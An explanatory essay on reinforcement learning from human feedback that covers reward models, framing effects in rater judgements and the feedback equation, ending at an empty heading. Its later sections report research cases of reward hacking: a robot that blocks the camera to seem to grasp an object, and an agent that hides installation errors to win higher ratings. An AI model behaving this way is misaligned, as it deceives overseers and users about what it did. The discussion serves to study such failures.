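# Framing effects in human feedback and the specification of reinforcement learning from human feedback

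## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it where good behaviour is easier to recognise than to define. For example, most people can read two answers to a medical question and pick one, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer. RLHF converts many such choices into a numerical score, then trains the system to produce outputs that score well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the standard procedure. By 2023, RLHF had become the main way of fine-tuning large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude before release.

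Developers call the people who give these judgements raters, labellers or annotators. A rater always answers a particular question, and that question can matter as much as the outputs being judged. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the dose of a drug. Answer A gives the dose and how often to take it. Answer B says more about the risks and suggests checking with a pharmacist first. The same rater might well pick A when asked "Which is more helpful?" and B when asked "Which is safer?". How the trained system handles dose questions then depends partly on which question the developer chose to ask.

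### Collecting judgements

RLHF starts from a model that can already write. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a vast body of text, then usually fine-tune it on demonstration answers written by people. They don't stop there, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely come with one correct answer to copy. Comparing two candidate answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

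The developer has the model produce two or more answers to the same prompt and shows them to a rater. The rater judges the example, written x, which in the drug case is the user's question plus answers A and B. The rater's reply is the feedback, written y. In the simplest format, y is "A" or "B".

Feedback formats vary. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early Anthropic interface in which the rater chats with the model and compares two candidate replies on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. Because the number of points is even, raters cannot record a tie, as they could at the midpoint of a five-point scale. Anthropic reduced the ratings to a binary choice before training, so strong and slight preferences counted the same. Companies also collect feedback from ordinary users. ChatGPT has shown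 people two replies side by side, other chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and image generators such as Midjourney record which of several pictures a user selects.

The AI developer and a data vendor negotiate much of what the paid rater sees before labelling begins. They agree on instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of priorities and corner cases. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000, with the first weeks spent largely on calibration. Lambert regards interface design as more art than science because there is little research on how small changes to an interface affect its users. Casper and colleagues similarly complained in 2023 that developers had to choose some wording for their instructions, but no public research had examined the effects of choosing one wording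 over another.

A choice between two answers is a relative judgement, so the chosen answer may be wrong if the other is worse. The usual training record consists of the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice. It omits the question the rater was asked, even if the rater chose A because that question was about helpfulness.

### Fitting a reward model

The system may produce millions of outputs during training, more than raters can judge. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. Typically they take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number. The reward model takes a prompt and one answer as input and outputs a score, r, for that answer.

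The difficulty is that raters have supplied choices, and the reward model has to produce scores. To get from one to the other, developers need a preference model, an assumed formula that links a rater's hidden valuation of the answers to the choices the rater reports. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons of any kind:

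P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the chance of preferring A is 50%. If A scores 0.5 higher than B, the chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62%. If A scores 2 higher, the chance is about 88%.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the developer computes the cross-entropy loss,

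loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

and training lowers its average over the whole dataset. Take the gap of 0.5 again. If the rater did choose A, the loss is −log 0.62, about 0.47. If the rater chose B, against the prediction, it is −log 0.38, about 0.97. Each label for A therefore pushes the two scores apart and each label for B pulls them back. Were 62 out of 100 raters to choose A, the two forces would balance at a gap of about 0.5.

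Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can identify only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every answer's score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a score of 3 is neither good nor bad by itself. The size of a gap depends only on how often raters choose one answer over the other. A 62–38 split yields the same gap whether the raters felt strongly and disagreed, or barely cared and guessed. The formula also can't distinguish raters who disagreed about the same question from raters who were answering different questions. If some of the raters who compared A with B had been answering "Which is safer?", their choices would enter the same sum as everyone else's.

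### Training the policy

In the third step, the developer returns to the language model, here called the policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to each prompt. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. One of the most widely used algorithms has been Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits the size of each update to keep training stable.

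Left to pursue the score alone, the policy may drift towards odd outputs that exploit errors in the reward model. Developers guard against this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy is trained to maximise the average, over prompts and answers, of

r(answer) − τ × (divergence of the policy from the starting model).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ is a positive number that sets the weight of the divergence.

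The choice of τ determines how strongly a modest majority among raters affects the trained policy. At the exact maximum of this objective, the odds of answer A against answer B equal their odds in the starting model multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / τ). Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and the reward model puts A ahead by 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% majority for A in the labels. With τ at 0.5, the odds become about 2.7 to 1, and the trained policy gives A in roughly 73% of the cases where it gives either. With τ at 0.1, they become about 148 to 1, and the policy hardly ever gives B. Real training only approximates this maximum, but it too tends to exaggerate small preferences.

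Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, the best known, trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This removes a stage of training, but the training signal still comes from human choices.

### The feedback equation and where it came from

Casper and colleagues write the usual description of data collection in one line:

x ~ π, y = f(H, x, ε)

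The example x is sampled from the current model π. The feedback y comes from a human H, whose desires are assumed to be consistent with some reward function. The term ε is random noise, such as a lapse in attention or wavering between two close answers. The function f is the process that takes H, x and ε and returns the judgement y.

The Bradley–Terry model is one choice of f. If H values A above B by 0.5, the judgement is "A" when ε, a random number between 0 and 1, falls below 0.62, and "B" otherwise. H's values set the probability of each judgement, and ε determines which one H gives. The equation has no term for the question the rater was answering, and whether it needs one is disputed. Casper and colleagues themselves offer an amended version in an appendix.

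Casper and colleagues trace the roots of RLHF to revealed preference theory in economics, which formalises the idea that one can learn people's goals from their behaviour. If a shopper regularly takes pears when apples cost the same, an economist infers that the shopper prefers pears, without needing to ask. Machine-learning researchers applied the idea to human–computer interaction and reinforcement learning well before language models became its main application. The idea fits raters less well than shoppers, because a shopper eats the pears, while a rater chooses an answer for somebody else to use, under instructions and for pay. The rater's choice therefore reveals at least as much about how the rater understood the task as about what the rater values.

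Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the ideas behind RLHF further back, from the advice in the *Port-Royal Logic* (1662) to weigh a good or an evil by its probability, through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures, to Frank Ramsey's work on probability, published in 1931. They conclude from this history that RLHF assumes that human preferences exist and that all of them can be measured and quantified. Both assumptions have had critics within economics. Some have argued that people also have preferences about their own preferences, so the accuracy of any preference model depends on how, and in what context, one defines the task.

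The optimisation methods have a separate origin in control theory, where engineers steer physical systems towards a target. In that field, a reward is a fixed function of the situation. For example, a motor uses the same amount of energy each time it makes the same movement from the same position, so repeated measurements differ only by instrument error. Lambert and colleagues argue that human preferences lack this stability because they drift with experience, and that developers carried over the expectation of a stable reward to a domain where it may not hold.

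### Where people still judge in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from two alternatives. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically, for instance against a known solution, and reward the model for being right. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A large language model judges the answer against each criterion, and a program combines the results into one number. Rubrics make the standard visible, but they depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

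With either alternative, someone still has to decide what counts as good. Even when a program can verify correctness, developers must decide whether to reward style, consistency or length as well, and by how much. In the drug case, software could check the stated dose against a reference table, but it could not look up how cautious the answer should be.

The leading laboratories continue to use human raters. Anthropic uses crowd workers, engaged through data platforms, for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026. Google lists human-preference data among the post-training data for the Gemini 3 Pro family in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union last updated in July. Google also sells preference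 tuning to business customers, who can tune Gemini models on their own pairs of preferred and rejected answers, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public, and that, as of 2026, no openly released model has included both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Teams without the money or contacts to buy human data often rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead.

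Human judgements can also enter indirectly, through the training of the AI judge. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains two models in alternation, one to write rubrics and the other to score single answers by them. Both are rewarded when the scores rank a pair of answers in the same order as the human label. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers image generation among other tasks, derives rubrics from labelled pairs. A model proposes five candidate rubrics for each pair, a check discards those that fail to support the recorded preference, and a further step merges the rest into a single set of criteria for the AI judge. In the drug example, this check would favour a criterion like "states the dose directly" if the raters had chosen A, and one like "refers the user to a pharmacist" if they had chosen B when asked which answer was safer.

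## What a framing effect is and how it differs from noise, missing information and persuasion

Psychologists call it a "framing effect" when people's answers change because a question is worded differently, even though the facts and what is being asked stay the same. A rater who picks answer A as more helpful and answer B as safer is not showing a framing effect, because those are answers to two different questions and both can be right.

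### The disease problem

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave students a short story about an unusual disease. Experts expect it to kill 600 people in the United States, and the government can adopt one of two programmes. One group of 152 students chose between these:

- Programme A: "200 people will be saved."
- Programme B: a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 people and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

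Programme A won 72% of the choices. A second group, of 155 students, read the same story with these options:

- Programme C: "400 people will die."
- Programme D: a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die.

Here only 22% chose the sure option, C, and 78% chose the gamble, D. Yet A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D. Each student saw only one version, so no student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they received the other version, since 72% chose the sure option in the first version and only 22% did in the second. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

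Tversky and Kahneman explain these choices with prospect theory, their account of choice under risk. People who read "saved" compare the outcomes with all 600 people dying, while people who read "die" compare them with nobody dying. According to the theory, each further life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore has more than a third of the value of saving 600, so the sure option looks better than a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. In the other version, 400 deaths seem more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 certain deaths.

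The results break a rule that Tversky and Kahneman take rational choice to require: a preference between two options should not reverse when only the description changes. They compare it to judging which of two mountains is taller, where the answer should not depend on the viewpoint. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) called this rule the invariance criterion, and it is now usually called description invariance. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, satisfies it automatically. As Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* explains, the theory values an option by its outcomes and their probabilities, so the wording never enters the calculation. The wording doesn't enter the feedback equation either, so that equation also satisfies the rule automatically.

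It can be hard to tell whether two descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean at least 200. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, which draws on 81 variants of such problems and samples of 906 and 521 people, reports that the usual framing effect can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the descriptions give the good part of each outcome, the bad part or both. In the original problem, the sure option gives only the good part in one version and only the bad part in the other, so some of the effect may come from what each version leaves out.

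### Same options, different way of answering

Description invariance, which concerns wording, has a companion principle called procedure invariance. It holds that people should rank the same options in the same order whatever method they use to answer. For example, the answer someone picks as the better of two should also be the one they score higher out of ten. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher rating.

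Asking people to choose an option can give a different result from asking them to reject one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes an experiment with two holiday destinations, one of which had both more attractions and more drawbacks. People tended to pick that destination both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. Cancelling one meant keeping the other, so the two questions led to opposite decisions. RLHF raters usually mark the better response rather than the worse one. The paper suggests that this may leave reward models better at distinguishing among good outputs than among bad ones, which would be a problem for a developer mainly concerned with harmful output.

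A developer who rewrites "helpful" as "useful" relies on description invariance, and a developer who replaces a choice between two answers with an eight-point scale relies on procedure invariance. Replacing "helpful" with "safe" relies on neither, because raters should be free to answer a new question differently.

Some cases fall between these categories. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Raters given the same instructions can therefore judge responses by different criteria.

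### Risky choice, attribute and goal framing

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, sorted framing effects into three types to clear up apparent confusions in the literature. The disease problem is an example of one type, risky choice framing, in which people choose between a sure thing and a gamble, and the wording presents the outcomes as gains or losses.

In attribute framing, people evaluate a single object whose description states one feature as either a positive proportion or the equivalent negative one. People rate ground beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". They also allocate more money to a research team when they read its success rate rather than its failure rate.

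Goal framing applies to attempts to get people to do something, such as wear a seatbelt. A campaign can stress the advantages of wearing one or the disadvantages of not wearing one. Stressing the disadvantages usually works better.

Attribute framing most closely matches most RLHF labelling. A coding assistant could report that its program "passes 18 of 20 tests" or "fails 2 of 20 tests", and raters might well prefer the first report. Risky choice framing could matter where raters compare a cautious plan with a risky one, for example in financial advice. Goal framing is more relevant to how much effort raters make, since labelling instructions can emphasise the benefits of careful work or the harm from careless work.

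The three types don't cover the layout of the screen, the order of the answers or a note about who wrote them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats these as related problems. It calls for interfaces that minimise framing effects and algorithms that account for order, and it separately discusses how seeing other people's labels or a system's predictions influences raters. A definition of framing effects for human feedback has to cover all of these.

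### Framing around the example and framing inside it

In human feedback, a framing effect is a change in judgement caused by a change in presentation or wording rather than in the relevant facts. The presentation includes the question, the instructions, the layout, the order and any stated background, but not the example itself. P(y | x, c) is the probability that a rater gives judgement y to example x under presentation c. The definition uses probabilities because the same rater may give different judgements even when nothing changes.

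Framing around the example occurs when

P(y | x, c) ≠ P(y | x, c′),

where c and c′ ask for the same judgement and convey the same relevant facts. Framing inside the example occurs when

P(y | x, c) ≠ P(y | x′, c),

where x and x′ have the same content in different words or a different style.

The two have different consequences for training. With framing around the example, the label depends on something the reward model never receives. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes such an experiment, which changed only the wording of the question raters answered.

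When the framing is inside the example, the reward model does receive the wording. The label still depends only on the text, as the feedback equation requires, but it no longer depends only on the text's meaning. Suppose two answers give the same dose and the same warning, and raters prefer the one with bullet points. A reward model can learn to predict that preference very accurately, and testing it on new labels from similar raters will not reveal a problem, because those raters also prefer bullet points.

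How much of a text counts as its meaning depends on what the developer wants. A preference for bullet points is a framing effect if raters are supposed to judge medical accuracy alone, but not if answers should be easy to scan, because bullet points then make an answer better.

### Hard cases

Casper and colleagues treat careless mistakes, missing information and misleading outputs as separate problems with human feedback. Any of them can affect a set of labels in ways that look like framing.

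**A rater misclicks.** Suppose 62% of raters prefer answer A, and 5% of raters on each side press the wrong button by accident. The recorded share for A falls to about 61%. Such slips pull results towards an even split, but they can't overturn a majority unless more than half of all clicks are slips. Collecting more labels gives a steadier estimate, but it would not have helped with the disease problem, where another thousand students reading the word "saved" would presumably have confirmed the 72%.

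Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer may reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it. They object when the choice varies with surface wording or presentation order, because the model should not learn that variation. Presentation can also turn misclicks from noise into a consistent error. For example, if the button for A is larger, accidental clicks will favour A.

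OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

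The lines solved the problem by helping evaluators see how far the hand was from the object, a relevant fact that was hard to make out in the original display. The evaluators had judged sensibly from poor information, so this was not a framing effect. It would have been one if they had seen the same lines throughout and given different verdicts when asked "Did the hand grasp the object?" and "Did the hand miss the object?"

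Casper and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF can sound confident even when they are wrong, which can lead people to rate them more favourably. To isolate the effect of tone, a researcher could write the same false claim in a flat style and a chatty one, and ask raters whether it is correct. If their answers differed between the two versions, the difference would be a framing effect. If they accepted both versions equally, the problem would be that they didn't know the answer.

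Persuasion is a broader category than framing. A chatbot can persuade a rater with a good argument or a genuine reference, which gives the rater better grounds for approving, or it can use tone alone. Hedges complicate the comparison because they have content. "I think the dose is 400 mg" expresses a doubt that "The dose is 400 mg" does not. A rater who gives weight to that doubt is treating the writer's confidence as evidence, which is sensible if confident writers tend to be right.

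**A note discloses that an AI wrote the text.** Whether this added fact should change a rating depends on whether authorship is relevant to what the rater is judging. It plausibly is for a letter of condolence, since many people care whether a person meant the words. It isn't for the grammar of a paragraph, which the rater can judge from the text alone. Medical claims that the rater can't check fall in between, because authorship is some evidence of their reliability. In ordinary RLHF, the model has written both answers. A note on both might reasonably lower both scores, but it gives the rater little reason to change which answer they prefer. A note on only one would falsely suggest that the two had different authors.

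### The objection that wording carries information

The disclosure case depends on what raters can infer, and some psychologists think the classic experiments do too. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that researchers have used the wrong test of equivalence. "The cup is half full" and "the cup is half empty" are logically equivalent, because each is true whenever the other is. But a listener also learns which description the speaker chose, and if speakers choose differently in different circumstances, the choice reveals something about the circumstances. They call this information leakage. On their view, two descriptions have to lead to the same decision only if they support the same relevant inferences.

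The argument needs only Bayes' rule. Let C be some fact that matters to the listener, and let "A" and "B" be two logically equivalent descriptions. If speakers are more likely to use "A" when C is true,

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C),

then a listener who hears "A" should think C more likely than one who hears "B":

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

Sher and McKenzie tested the premise with dice. Some participants had a die with five white sides and one black, and others had a die with five black sides and one white. Each participant rolled the die six times and described the result. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% reported the number of blacks if black was the rare colour, but 36% did if black was the common one. Participants tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected. A listener who initially thought the two dice equally likely and then hears "black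 three times out of six" should put the chance that black was the rare colour at 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker had reported the whites instead, that chance would be about 21%.

Listeners respond to this regularity. Participants in another experiment poured water from a full glass into an empty one. They were then more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup" than when the experimenter asked for "a half-full cup". Follow-up questions showed that they had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

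A patient who hears about a treatment's "20% mortality rate" can therefore reasonably suspect that its mortality is unusually high. The philosopher Levy (2022) similarly argues in *Framing provides reasons* that a frame can serve as implicit testimony, which rational people should take into account. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this kind of explanation with the traditional one, in which "lean" simply has more pleasant associations than "fat". Leong (2017) describes another account, in which people who read "lean" start by recalling good things about the beef and end up recalling more of them. If either the association account or the recall account is right, the effect has nothing to do with the quality of the beef.

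The evidence for leakage is good for attribute framing and much weaker for risky choice. Sher and McKenzie gave participants complete descriptions of both disease programmes, asked which they preferred, and had them describe the programmes to an imaginary committee. The sure option was described in terms of lives saved by 81% of those who preferred it and 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so the wording can reveal the speaker's preference. But participants' descriptions of the gamble mostly mentioned both lives saved and deaths, unlike the descriptions in the original problem, and Sher and McKenzie say they don't know how important leakage is there.

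It also seems unable to explain another of Tversky and Kahneman's results. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together, and 73% chose a sure gain of $240 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, a 25% chance of winning $1,000 and a sure loss of $750. The popular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in either event. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. It is hard to think of anything the first group could have inferred from the wording that would justify taking less money.

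For RLHF, though, I'd put most weight on who chooses the words.

In conversation, a speaker picks words to suit the particular thing they are describing. A developer typically writes one question for thousands of examples before seeing any of them. The wording is then equally likely whether a given answer is good or bad (P("A" | C) equals P("A" | not C)), so the rater can learn nothing about that answer from the wording. The wording may still reveal what the developer cares about. For example, "Which answer is less harmful?" suggests that the developer is worried about harm. That inference helps raters if the developer wants them to judge harm, but misleads them otherwise.

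The wording inside the example, however, comes from the policy. Raters who have learned that confident human writers tend to know their subject may assume the same of a chatbot. If training rewards a confident tone whether or not the answer is right, the tone stops being evidence of accuracy, and relying on it, though sensible with human writers, produces bad labels.

### The objection that some framing effects are rational

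The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) goes further than Sher and McKenzie. In *Against extensionality*, he argues that people can rationally value an outcome differently under two descriptions, even when they know both describe the same outcome and have nothing left to infer. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

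Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. The defence is that each description brings out genuine reasons that the other hides, and a person facing a complicated decision ought to respond to all of them. This defence does not apply to the choices people make in the classic experiments, where Bermúdez notes that they typically fail to notice the options are equivalent and back-pedal once somebody points it out. Showing them both descriptions together also reduces the effect.

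Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, argues that rational framing effects are consistent with the invariance rule if frames are part of what people choose between. If this also applies to feedback, the rater judges the example together with its frame, and a training record that keeps only the example omits part of what the rater judged.

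Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, accept much of Bermúdez's conclusion but give a different reason for it. Description invariance assumes that a rational person can rank any two options as better, worse or exactly equal, but often nobody can. Someone may value a mug at somewhere between $5 and $10 without having an exact price. Or two values may conflict, as they did for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. If neither option outranks the other, choosing differently when the description changes need not be a mistake.

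Raters can face small versions of the same conflict. In the drug example, giving the dose without further warnings respects the user's right to decide but leaves a careless user at greater risk. A rater may accept both descriptions and have no settled view about which matters more. The label could then depend on which one the instructions emphasise, even though the rater has made no error.

### When a shift counts as a distortion

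A framing effect is therefore weak evidence that a rater is irrational. The developer's narrower concern is whether the label reflects the rater's judgement of the quality the feedback is meant to measure. A shift in judgement between two versions of a question distorts the label if both versions ask about that quality and give the rater the same true, relevant facts. By this standard, even a reasonable inference from the wording can distort a label if the developer chose the wording without regard to the answer.

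Showing the rater both versions side by side is a useful check. If the rater withdraws one of the judgements, they have found a mistake. If they stand by both, as Agamemnon would, they have a conflict that a single label can't express, and recording either judgement as their whole view distorts it.

Finding a distortion does not show which label to keep. Researchers could check whether the robot hand was really holding the object, but the disease problem has no such check. Neither "saved" nor "die" is the neutral word, and the experiment gives no reason to treat the 72% who chose the sure option under "saved" as a more accurate figure than the 22% who chose it under "die".

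## Whether feedback is a function of the example shown

The usual feedback equation, y = f(H, x, ε), lets a judgement depend on the rater H, the example x and random noise ε, and on nothing else. Framing around the example contradicts it directly, but wording and layout aren't the only things the equation leaves out. To read the labels as a record of how good each example is, a developer has to make four assumptions:

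1. The example contains everything that matters to how good the behaviour was.
2. The presentation makes no difference to the judgement.
3. The rater's standard does not depend on the rater's beliefs about the system, or on what the label is for.
4. Any remaining variation is independent noise, so an error in one label makes an error in another no more likely.

All four are false as general claims. How badly they fail depends on the task. The failures matter less for a developer collecting comparisons of short chatbot answers than for one whose raters judge an agent that works unobserved for an hour.

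### The amended equation

In the appendix where they amend the usual equation, Casper and colleagues call it misspecified, meaning that its form doesn't match the process that produces the data. They object that RLHF involves many humans rather than one, that a reward function can't represent a person's values, that people act differently in different contexts, and that people sometimes help to produce the examples. Their replacement is

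H₁, H₂ ~ ΔH

x ~ s(π, H₁, c₁)

y = f(v(π, x), H₂, c₂)

The developer draws people from a population, ΔH. One of them, H₁, helps produce the example x through some process s, such as chatting with the policy π. Another, H₂, judges the example. H₁ and H₂ can be the same person, as when a rater talks to a chatbot and then compares two of its replies. The process s can also take examples from a source other than the policy. Without the subscripts, the label is y = f(v(π, x), H, c).

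The rendering function v turns the behaviour into what the rater sees. It can remove information, as when a camera flattens a three-dimensional scene into a picture, or add it, as when interpretability tools show the rater some of a model's internal workings. The function takes the policy as well as the example as input because such a tool might show the rater a difference between two systems that write the same sentence.

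The context c covers the circumstances of the judgement. Casper and colleagues say only that people's behaviour varies over time and between contexts, so c is broad. It can include the question, the instructions, the order of the answers, the rater's tiredness and the rater's beliefs about the system. Layout could belong to either v or c. The simplest division is to use v only for what the rater can see of the behaviour itself and put the rest into c.

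The choice of raters matters because rater pools can differ so much between companies. Casper and colleagues report that roughly half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, that roughly half were aged 25 to 34, and that the company selected raters whose judgements agreed with those of its researchers. A company that hired differently might get different labels for the same examples, even if every rater was careful.

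The amended equation has no ε. Taken literally, it implies that two labels for the same example can differ only if the raters, the contexts, or what the screen showed differed. Developers could then, in principle, record much of what they usually call noise.

Casper and colleagues' equation lists things a label might depend on, but they don't run the experiments needed to find out how much each one matters. An experiment on presentation can keep the example fixed, change one item in c, and check whether the labels change, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* does with the question. One reliable shift would refute the general assumption that feedback depends only on the example, but it would be little evidence of how large the problem is in ordinary labelling. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sensibly treats independence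 from context as a matter of degree, with some feedback much more specific to a person or task than other feedback.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object is the standard example of a display that omits something important. Casper and colleagues think developers can handle such cases by giving raters everything the policy observes, though they concede that this information may be hard to present in a form people can follow. Limited attention can do as much harm as a bad camera angle. They cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

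Suppose first that raters do see everything and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. Enough comparisons will then determine how much they value each course of events, up to a constant that has no bearing on what the policy should do. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what changes when raters see only a part. Call the full course of events w and the part that reaches the rater o. The rater has a belief B(w | o), which is the probability of each course of events given what is on the screen, and values o at

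Σ B(w | o) × G(w), summed over every possible w,

where G(w) is what w would be worth to the rater. Ordinary RLHF ignores the difference between o and w. It mistakes this apparent value for the real one and trains the policy to raise it.

Their main example is an agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can discard error messages so they don't appear in the log. When a package is missing from the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

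In an invented example, a working installation is worth 10, no attempt 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −10, since the user may not discover it for days. Installation works half the time, and a success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent hides its errors. An agent that reports its errors is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 on average. An agent that hides them is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. But a rater who sees an empty log, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance of no attempt, values that log at −2. The agent that hides its errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4, so RLHF selects it. It stops looking better than the agent that reports errors only once the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50% or more. In simulations of their own version, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched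 to honest logging at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message by default, and the rater would rather not read a long log. If the rater assumes that silence means the agent skipped the installation, they will still prefer the long log to none, so the agent learns to produce pages of unwanted detail.

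Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these faults must appear whenever RLHF on partial views goes wrong. A policy's apparent value equals its true value, plus the rater's average overestimate, minus the rater's average underestimate. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best policy, so its average overestimate must be larger, its average underestimate smaller, or both. Lang and colleagues call the larger overestimate deceptive inflation. They call it overjustification when the policy reduces the underestimate in a way that lowers its true value, as with the long logs. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that neither policy is optimal by the other's standard.

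The developer can sometimes correct for this by modelling what the rater believes. But in the first installation example, a success produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. However many comparisons the rater makes, the developer can infer only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function that gives a huge bonus for success with errors suppressed fits the data as well as the true one does. Lang and colleagues tested four settings with a simulated rater in which ordinary RLHF had failed to find the best policy. Modelling the rater's beliefs correctly led to the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those three results to luck.

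People are also unlikely to hold a probability for every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with beliefs about features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball or whether a proof is correct. The developer then treats the rater's approval as evidence about the behaviour the rater thought had occurred. If the robot hand is only hovering in front of the ball but a rater believes it has grasped the ball and approves, the approval is evidence that grasping is good, not that hovering is. The model also covers raters who see the whole example but misjudge it, such as someone who reads every line of a proof and is still wrong about whether it works.

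Lang and Forré show that the true values can be recovered if the rater's beliefs across all the observations vary enough to span every combination of features that can occur. In their model, each feature adds to the total value in proportion to its strength, so this condition amounts to having enough independent equations to solve for the unknowns. Since nobody has a list of the features a rater uses, they suggest building a broader belief model out of a large pretrained model. This proposal is preliminary, and they do not test it with an experiment.

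In all of this work, the label can still be a function of what is on the screen, because the same log always has the same apparent value if the rater's beliefs stay fixed. But it is wrong to assume that this function measures the quality of the behaviour. Once beliefs vary, the label is no longer a function of the screen alone. A rater who had read that morning about agents that hide their errors could reasonably judge the same empty log differently from a rater who had not.

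Lang and colleagues also consider an ideal rater who knows exactly how the policy tends to behave and reasons perfectly about the evidence. This rater's feedback would be right on average even with nothing on the screen. They call this case unrealistic, but it points to a problem with the third assumption. If the example leaves out something important, a good rater should use beliefs about the system to fill the gap, so the assumption fails because the rater is doing the job well.

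### Praise that depends on the learner

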